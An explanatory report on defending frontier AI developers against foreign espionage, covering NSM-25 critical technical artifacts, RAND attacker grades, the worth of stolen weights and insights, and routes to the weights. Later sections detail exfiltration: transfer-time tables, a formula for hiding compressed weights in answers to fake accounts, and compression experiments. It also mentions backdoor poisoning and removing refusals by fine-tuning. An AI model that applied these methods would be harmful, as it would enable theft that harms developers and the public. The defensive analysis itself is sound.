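# Protecting Frontier AI Supply Chains and Critical Technical Artifacts from Foreign Intelligence Threats

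## What foreign intelligence services want from AI companies

Foreign intelligence services now target the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of what these companies hold would let another country build or run a powerful AI system for a fraction of the original cost. Other assets, such as the chip factories and data centers behind the systems, matter because an adversary could tamper with them or shut them down. Most of the leading companies and public cases are American, but the companies' suppliers are spread across the world.

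### How companies make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best in existence when its developer builds it. Most are large language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and produce a reply. The model weights, a very long list of numbers, hold the model's abilities. A training program starts with random numbers and adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, until the model predicts its training text well.

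Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, trace modern AI to three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Work on algorithms produces the earliest valuable artifact, the design idea. Before a large training run, researchers test ways to arrange the network, clean the data and adjust the weights. The know-how they gain about designing and training models is called algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an insight may be a trick that can be explained in a few sentences or a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. It may be in a slide deck, a chat message or the memory of someone about to change jobs.

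Data and code come next. RAND (2024) noted that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it than over their other assets. Their methods of selecting and cleaning the data are more likely to be secret, as is their training code.

During the main training run, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint is already a usable model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the weaknesses that let attackers bypass a company's main defenses, and forgotten checkpoints are likely examples. After the main run, developers refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Post-training costs much less than the main run and can make a model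 far more capable, so its recipes are worth stealing.

All this produces the final weights. RAND reported that the weights of frontier models in 2024 took up terabytes of storage, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, someone who obtained the weights would need only enough computing power and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network), which the weights may reveal.

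To sell access to a model, an AI company loads copies of its weights onto data center servers that answer customers' requests over the internet. This keeps the weights on networked machines at all times. The serving systems also contain algorithmic insights, such as methods that make a model answer faster or more cheaply. The answers are valuable too, because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

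### Critical technical artifacts and critical nodes

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which President Biden issued on October 24, gave US agencies a common term for these assets: critical technical artifacts (CTAs). The term appears in Section 3.2, on foreign intelligence threats. The memorandum defines CTAs as information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if anyone other than the developer had it. The definition covers model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. It also allows that future kinds of AI might rely on different artifacts.

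It is less clear whether training methods count as CTAs. Under the formal definition, a CTA is usually specific to one model or a group of related models, and a good training method is not. Another passage of section 3.2 lists training techniques and algorithmic improvements alongside CTAs, which suggests they are separate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum, *Noteworthy* (2024), in which CNAS's Janet Egan nevertheless took the term to cover sensitive algorithms. Her reading is more useful to defenders because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, stolen weights give a thief one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to apply it.

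Section 3.2 also uses the term "critical nodes" without defining it. The term ordinarily means points in the AI supply chain whose compromise or loss would do outsized damage. That supply chain includes everything a frontier model depends on: chip design and manufacture, data centers, power, software, data, staff and vendors. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress some likely candidates, including TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker; ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines; and Foxconn, which assembles many AI servers. Power equipment in a data center can also be a critical node. Unlike artifacts, which are dangerous once someone else has a copy, nodes can cause harm when compromised or lost even if nothing is stolen.

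Biden's orders under section 3.2 mostly aimed to find weak points. Within 90 days, staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, were to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to help agencies spot threats to AI and chip companies. Within 180 days, ODNI was to identify the critical nodes and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks, was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to critical technical artifacts or training know-how.

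The memorandum also warns about "gray-zone methods", such as a country demanding that a company hand over technology or store its data locally. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes these as tactics that trigger no clear legal response.

Both deadlines fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025, so the work depended on an administration that had not ordered it. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The published text does not use the terms "critical technical artifacts" or "critical nodes", but Trump still told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026)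 described protection from foreign theft and manipulation as one of the new memorandum's aims.

### Theft, sabotage and disruption

In NSPM-11, AI security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. These are long-standing categories in computer security, and each corresponds to a different harm.

Stealing information breaches its confidentiality but leaves the owner's copy in place, which is part of why this kind of theft is hard to notice. In January 2026, a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. Specialists differ on how much a model's size helps protect it from theft. Bill Drexel's CNAS commentary called frontier models easy to store, transport and steal, while RAND expected their size to make unauthorized copying easier to detect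 or prevent. Model size does not protect ideas that a person can pass on in conversation.

Sabotage is a loss of integrity, meaning the company keeps its model but somebody has altered it. An adversary who could tamper with training data or code might plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior the attacker can trigger later. A senior FBI official told reporters that foreign adversaries were interested in tainting commercial AI software, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. This statement is evidence of interest, not of a proven operation.

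Disruption is a loss of availability. *U.S. Tech Giants Flocked to the Persian Gulf. Now They Are Targets* (Satariano and Mozur, March 2026) reported that Iran had threatened to attack the infrastructure of Amazon, Google and other American companies in the region. A supplier can also cause disruption without violence. Feith cited Deye, a Chinese maker of inverters (devices that convert current for the power grid), which showed during a commercial dispute in 2024 that it could remotely disable equipment already installed abroad.

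A defense against one of these harms can make another worse. A company that kept a single copy of its weights in a sealed room would make them very hard to steal, but it couldn't serve customers and might lose the weights in a fire. Both RAND studies focus on theft, so the most detailed public analysis covers only part of the problem.

### How counterintelligence differs from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity protects systems by closing holes in software, controlling who can log in and looking for intruders, largely without regard to who they are. Counterintelligence is the work of identifying, understanding and stopping the activities of foreign intelligence services. It starts with who the adversary is, what it wants and whom it works through. NSM-25 lists techniques that foreign competitors have used to collect American scientific knowledge: research collaborations, investment schemes, insider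 threats and advanced cyber espionage. Of these, only cyber espionage is mainly a job for a network security team.

Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* reports an approach described by Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division. Foreign officers or their proxies set up an online consulting firm, sometimes with AI-generated personas, and offer an employee paid work. The first task is harmless, perhaps a short research paper, but later requests move toward proprietary information. A firewall would detect this very late, if ever, because the employee is authorized to open the files. A counterintelligence officer would ask who owns the consulting firm and whether it has approached anyone else on the same project.

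The government has an advantage in answering such questions because it can collect intelligence abroad and compare reports from many companies. How well it uses that advantage is disputed. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026).

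### The actors that officials and reporters name

Asked in October 2026 about espionage against AI companies, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said that both commercial and state-sponsored spying were real. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as listing the Chinese, Russians, Iranians and North Koreans as having "significant technical capability". He was describing their ability, and the public evidence of actual spying on AI companies varies a lot by country.

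China has the longest record. CrowdStrike, an American security company, judged that China-linked hackers were the biggest espionage threat to technology firms between April 2025 and March 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*. It attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on the sector to them (Washington Times, 2026). The count covers hardware, software and IT services as well as AI, and CrowdStrike named no victims, so it is better evidence of broad Chinese hacking than of break-ins at frontier AI companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory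 names six Chinese AI firms*.

CrowdStrike reported that Russian and Iranian groups heavily target technology companies for intelligence and sometimes use destructive malware, so they pose a risk of sabotage and disruption as well as theft. North Korea's best-known method is to place its own people in remote IT jobs under false identities. Most of their pay goes to the North Korean government, and their jobs give it access it can use to collect intelligence.

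The evidence that Gulf states spy on AI companies is thin. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reported that the engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the charge was illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work as a foreign agent. A suspect's nationality is not evidence that a government was involved. The Gulf's role as a host for data centers is better documented. Amazon has built data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and has begun projects worth more than $10 billion in Saudi Arabia.

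Corporate rivals want many of the same secrets as foreign intelligence services. OpenAI has warned its staff about both competitors and state-sponsored actors, and has been in litigation with Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files. A company that discovers a leak may not know at first whether a competitor or a government is behind it, and a secret that a competitor takes may later reach a government.

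### RAND's five grades of attacker

A company cannot defend equally well against everyone, so RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five grades, operational capacity (OC) 1 to 5. It pairs each grade with a security level meant to stop it. The figures below are RAND's rough upper bounds for a single operation in each grade.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Typical examples |
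|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; or, for an insider, fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
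| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and other fields | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the strongest states value most |

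The grades describe operations, so a country has no fixed grade. The same service might spend a few weeks on one target and several years on another. RAND also stresses that the grades are thresholds along a continuum, and that each grade includes the abilities of those below it. The budgets understate a state's resources because they cover only the specific operation, not the tools and networks the service already has. An OC4 operation against GPT-4 at the full $10 million would have cost about an eighth of the model's reported training cost.

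RAND's OC3 category awkwardly groups a criminal gang with no access and a senior researcher with a great deal of it, because RAND judges that robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. A North Korean operative on a company's payroll is even harder to classify, with both an insider's access and a government's backing.

RAND's interviewees agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about OC1 to OC3. Many of the national security experts among them said that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND thinks that current assessments may underestimate the threat. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A company that trains frontier models would be unwise to assume that it is not a target.

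## What each stolen artifact is worth to a rival state

An attacker who spends $10 million on a single operation expects to gain more than that. The value of a stolen artifact depends on what the thief can do with it, what else the thief needs to use it, and how long it stays better than anything the thief could build or download.

### Comparing the artifacts

| Artifact | What a thief could do with it | What else the thief needs | How fast its value fades |
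|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, adapt it, study it or sell copies | Chips and power to run it; a team that can set up the servers | Over months, as the thief's own models or free ones catch up |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Finish the training its own way; see a model before release | The same, plus skill in post-training | Over months, though the thief may start before the release |
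| Training code | Repeat the victim's training runs and skip years of engineering | Thousands of chips, data, and engineers who can adapt the code to other hardware | Over one or two generations of models |
| Algorithmic insights | Train better models on the same chips | Many chips, data and skilled researchers | Anywhere from weeks to years |
| Training data | Skip the cost of collecting and cleaning it | Chips to train on it | Slowly for expert-written data; quickly for text that anyone can collect |
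| Evaluation results | Learn what unreleased models can do, which methods worked and where safeguards fail | Analysts, and researchers who can act on the findings | Over weeks or months, until the next model or fix |

The entries for weights and insights draw on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who compare the two directly. The other entries are inferences from how developers use each artifact.

A thief can use final weights sooner than any other stolen artifact, because running a model takes no new research. An unreleased model is worth more to steal than one on sale, because the thief has no legal way to try it. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China titled *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not open to the public that April. Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what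 it could do.

A stolen model is also worth less if the thief can't trust it. Lohn noted that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, and that the Chinese government is wary of foreign AI that its developers might be able to manipulate. This risk makes a stolen model less attractive for critical systems, but it matters less to an intelligence service that only wants to study the model.

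A checkpoint saved before post-training makes a poor product, but its developer usually hasn't yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. Training code reveals a company's defenses as well as its methods. When Anthropic code leaked in 2026, readers found a routine for degrading the models of anyone who tried to copy the company's product.

Evaluation results get the least attention of the six artifacts, but some can be used directly in an attack. Lohn said that companies such as Anthropic hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, which makes them more tempting targets. Each flaw loses its value once everyone has installed the fix, which can take a long time because some systems are hard to shut down or restart.

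### Why insights are harder to lock down than weights

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers. RAND's second security level for weights bars staff from storing them on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that insights cannot be confined in this way, because researchers need them to do their jobs. One training recipe may be in code, documents and researchers' memories, so a thief can get it by hacking, taking papers or talking to researchers.

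The most valuable insights can be small. The core idea of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Outsiders can get hints of some insights from a model's answers and speed, but others, such as a subtle training trick, leave no trace they could notice.

Algorithmic insights are worth stealing because they lower costs. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

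Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, mainly at a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to steal insights. Six apply only to insights, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

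The report sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), which match RAND's five attacker grades. Each level adds to the measures in the one below and to RAND's separate levels for weights.

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL1 adds a few controls to those that already protect weights, such as software that monitors important computers for intrusions. At ISL2, a company encrypts its disks, limits access by role, handles employee departures properly and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

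ISL3, designed to defend against criminal gangs and insiders, formalizes this need-to-know rule. The company divides its research into named compartments, each with its own list of authorized people, and uses software to enforce the boundaries. Staff cannot use personal devices for AI research or plug in removable storage, and the company monitors their activity on its systems for signs of theft.

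ISL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services. Work on insights moves to networks with no outside connection. Encryption separates the compartments, so even a planted employee could reach only one. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places.

ISL5 restricts the most sensitive work to isolated, physically hardened facilities. No one may work in more than one top compartment, staff need government-style clearance, and some might live on site. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

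The specialists largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different projects, which is partly how they make progress. A company can therefore choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. This makes sense if its insights will soon be public or if its likely rivals lack the chips to use them. Otherwise, it gives the insights weaker protection even though they stay valuable longer than the weights.

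### A worked example: six months behind, two months to deploy

Suppose a rival state's best models are six months behind those of an American company, and both sides improve at the same steady pace. The rival copies a model's weights on the day the company releases it. It needs two months to get the model running and has enough chips to do so. The company releases a better model every four months.

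Suppose the theft also reveals a training method that halves the computing power needed for a given result, and the rival takes six months to adapt the method and train a model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that computing power for training frontier models grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add roughly another threefold, or about fifteenfold combined. At that pace, halving the computing power needed is worth about three months of progress.

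The table gives each side's best model in months of progress ahead of (+) or behind (−) the stolen one.

| Months after the theft | Victim's latest release | Rival, no theft | Rival with stolen weights | Rival with weights and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 8 | +8 | +2 | +2 | +5 |
| 12 | +12 | +6 | +6 | +9 |

In month 2 the rival is running the same model that the victim sells, a gain of four months over its own work. The victim's next release, in month 4, puts the rival behind again, by four months, and the rival's gain over its own work shrinks to two months. By month 6 the rival's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the weights add nothing. The useful life of the weights is the rival's lag minus the time it takes to deploy them. If deployment took six months, the theft would be worthless in this calculation.

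The method stays valuable for longer than the weights. Every model the rival trains from month 6 is three months more advanced than it would have been, until the rival would have discovered the method anyway. If that takes another year, the method gives the rival a gain of three months of progress that lasts twelve months, while the weights give an average gain of two months that lasts four. If value is the size of the gain multiplied by its duration, the method is worth four and a half times as much. But if the victim published the method in month 7, it would be worth less than the weights.

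The value of stolen weights depends most on how far behind the rival is. Stealing an unreleased model three months ahead of the public one would extend the weights' useful life from four months to seven. Better protection against other ways of catching up has a similar effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely, through distillation among other means. If China were 13 months behind, stolen weights would stay useful for 11 months. A company that blocks distillation therefore gives rivals a stronger reason to steal its weights.

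### Whether stolen weights are useful without chips

China is short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Energy is less of a constraint because China has plenty of it. Yet according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

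Chinese companies also rent and smuggle American chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips in large clusters abroad, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A US rule issued on November 16, 2026 requires a license for overseas data centers to give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, Chinese companies would find it harder to offer a stolen model to millions of customers. ChinaTalk asks whether the rule might also lead them to try harder to steal weights and algorithmic secrets.

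The objection is therefore much stronger against commercial use of stolen weights than against government use. A spy agency that wants a model to find software flaws or sort through intercepted messages needs far fewer chips than a company running a mass-market chatbot. Chinese researchers cannot train on the chips the agency uses, but a state can decide that the trade-off is worthwhile.

The value of stolen methods depends more on a rival's access to chips. A rival with no large training cluster gains little, though it could sell the method to someone who has one. Methods that save chips are worth more to a rival that has some but not enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained models that matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, partly thanks to better algorithms.

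China may not stay short of chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites a UBS forecast that Chinese-made AI processors could rise from 40% of the country's supply in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2028. But the forecast is for market share, so China could still have too few chips even if it proves right.

### Open-weight models as a substitute for theft

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If these open-weight models were as good as the best closed ones, a rival state would have little reason to steal weights. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

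The gap between open-weight and frontier models appears to be larger in cyber abilities, the area that matters most to intelligence services. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models trail. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private benchmarks and concluded that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

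How much this weakens the case for theft depends on the thief. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so China gains nothing new from them. For China, the relevant gap is the six months or so between its models and America's. A state with no frontier developer of its own can download a model that is perhaps four months old. On the worked example's assumptions, stolen weights would give it an advantage for only two months. Open models also limit what a thief could earn by reselling stolen weights. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the weights have much financial value when free models are only a couple of months behind.

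### Whether one theft can lead to lasting progress

Someone who steals a finished model's weights does not learn how to build the next model. Banerjee agrees that weights alone give little insight into research and development, but says an attacker able to take them has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. The two kinds of theft are hard to separate in practice because the same people and systems handle both the weights and the code that produced them.

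Written secrets still leave out much practical knowledge. Lohn observed that even with stolen designs for the most advanced chip-printing machines, a thief would lack the decades of experience needed to keep them running. Much of what AI researchers know is also unwritten, although companies are now recording more of it for their AI systems to use, which makes it easier to steal.

A capable enough stolen model could also help a rival state do research. CNAS (2026) warned that AI may soon speed up its own development, so that gains taken from American models would compound. It cited MiniMax, a Chinese company that says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. CNAS was writing about distillation, but the argument applies at least as well to stolen weights, which a thief can run without usage limits or the risk of losing an account. Research also needs chips for experiments, which the stolen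 model cannot supply. On present evidence, a single theft of weights gains a rival a few months, and lasting gains require either the methods as well or repeated access.

### What happens to a stolen model's safeguards

Companies limit misuse of their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring customers, blocking certain requests and closing accounts. The monitoring, blocking and account closures run on the company's own systems, so they no longer apply when someone else runs the weights. A thief can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, a problem that developers of open-weight models also face. The company cannot update or recall the stolen copy.

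The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added such safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model and pass copies to others.

This danger outlasts the model's commercial value. A model that is six months out of date gives a rival state no advantage over its competitors, but if it could help a novice make a weapon before, it still can after better models appear. The theft stops adding to the risk only when models with the same abilities and no working safeguards are freely available, or when governments and laboratories have better defenses against the weapons.

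## How model weights could be copied out of a company's systems

To use a model's weights, a thief must move a very large file out of the company's network before anyone stops the transfer. The difficulty depends on where the weights are, who can read them there, and how fast data can leave the network.

### Where the weights are and who can read them

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips and change constantly. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights stay on a small number of tightly managed clusters at this stage, and that a snapshot soon goes out of date. The engineers who run the training job can read the weights, and so can any program with the job's permissions.

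Checkpoints and final weights then go into central storage, where they stop changing. Anyone with the right login can read them, even if the login is stolen. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To ease the conflict, RAND suggests letting staff use the weights only through software that limits what they can copy. A researcher could then run an experiment and see the results without getting a copy of the weights.

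In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry group on protecting AI labs, said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected companies to move them back into data centers. Weights are harder to protect on a laptop because it travels, joins other networks and may be monitored less closely than a server.

Once a company sells access to a model, the number of copies of its weights grows, because each group of servers that answers customers holds the full weights in chip memory. Many of these servers belong to cloud companies, so the AI company controls the software but not the building, the cables or the neighboring machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models go to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, based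 on the regions where customers can use the models. That would put more people near the weights, though it does not show that anyone at those companies can read them.

RAND also counts two less visible settings, one where a company runs models for its own staff and one where a customer runs models on its own premises. In the second, the developer depends almost entirely on the customer's security.

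### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and scores how likely each of five grades of attacker would be to succeed. The table below sorts the routes into six classes and shows how many give each grade of attacker at least a 60% chance of success.

| Class of route | Routes | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
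|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws and stolen logins | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Defeating or avoiding access controls | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Weaknesses specific to AI systems | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical access and interception | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| People inside the company | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All routes | 38 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

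A lone professional (OC2) can exploit software that the company has not updated or trick its employees. The number of routes grows most at OC3 (criminal gangs and insiders) and OC5 (top-priority operations by the strongest states), with 11 added at each. At OC4 (standard operations by leading intelligence services), the only likely way around the access controls is to find an extra, less secure copy of the weights. RAND puts the chance of this above 80%, which is the strongest reason in the table to keep few copies.

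RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these percentages are not the odds of a complete theft. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and a frontier developer should be able to do better. However, a determined intelligence service can try many routes, and strong defenses against one do not protect against the others. In two of the AI-specific routes, model extraction and distillation, the attacker works from the model's answers instead of copying the file.

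The experts largely agreed on the digital routes but much less on physical access, suppliers and human sources, so the lower half of the table is less reliable than the top. The left-hand columns are probably the most out of date. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An amateur with a capable AI agent may now rate at least one grade higher than RAND's 2024 scores imply.

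### How size gives the defender time

Whichever route an attacker takes, the last step is usually to send the weights out over a network. Their size helps the defender because large files take longer to send. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the company caps the data leaving the systems that hold them at 1 megabyte per second. Sending all the weights would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Compressing the weights or raising the cap would shorten this proportionally.

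| Compression | Data to send | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 10 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

A security team has a good chance of noticing a transfer that takes 23 days, and may notice one that takes 35 hours if people are on duty at the weekend. A transfer of under six hours fits into one night, so only an automatic block would be likely to stop it.

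The cap on outbound data has to cover all the machines together. If a thousand servers could each send a megabyte per second, an attacker who controlled them all could take the uncompressed model in 33 minutes.

A cap this tight on outgoing data suits a research cluster better than a popular chatbot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million daily users would then send out 3 terabytes of text every day, more than the whole model. An attacker who used all that capacity would cut off the customers, which someone would notice quickly. But the cap must allow for normal traffic and busy hours, and an attacker can try to hide stolen data within that allowance.

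### The compression experiments

Brown and colleagues study this kind of hiding. Their attacker already controls the servers that answer customers and can read the weights there. The company allows only as much outbound traffic as its users need and inspects it for unusual formats, so the attacker has to conceal pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers to fake accounts. The number of days this takes is

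T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance p of catching the attacker each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

The estimates are for a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights taking up 3.6 terabytes. The assumed attacker has up to 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of up to one tenth, 32-fold compression, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the attacker's figures at their upper limits, the formula gives these results.

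| What an average user receives each day | Days, uncompressed | Chance of success | Days, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | Over 99% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99% | 0.2 | Over 99% |

Compression therefore matters most for a text-only service, where it makes an otherwise hopeless theft feasible. But adding one image a day to each account's traffic helps the attacker more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out finished images and sound, so that a thief with access to the model servers could copy data out only at the rate of text.

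The success rates depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance that the company catches the attacker. If that chance were 1%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%. The model also leaves out the possibility that a busier attacker is easier to spot, and the computing work of compressing the weights on the company's machines, which the company might detect.

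The experiments test how far weights can be compressed. Companies commonly compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with shared approximations, restored the full set, and trained the model a little further.

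They got their best result with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens (short pieces of text), about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

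A 7-billion-weight model did worse, though it had much less retraining. It lost 5 points at about fivefold compression and 22 points, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at about tenfold. The evidence for 16-fold compression with little loss therefore comes from one very small model.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is even weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, 160-fold, to a tenth of a bit per weight. The restored weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers lacked the resources to test whether the model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, which is a reason for frontier developers to worry. For now, the 35-hour figure is a more defensible planning assumption than the six-hour one, though neither is proven for a frontier model.

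Damage to the copied weights matters if a state wants them because they are more capable than its own models. If they are only a few months ahead, a copy that has lost that much ability is no better than what the state already has.

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves:

- Training a model to be harder to compress made compression only 3% to 10% more costly. If that meant 10% more data to send, it would add three and a half hours to the 35-hour theft.
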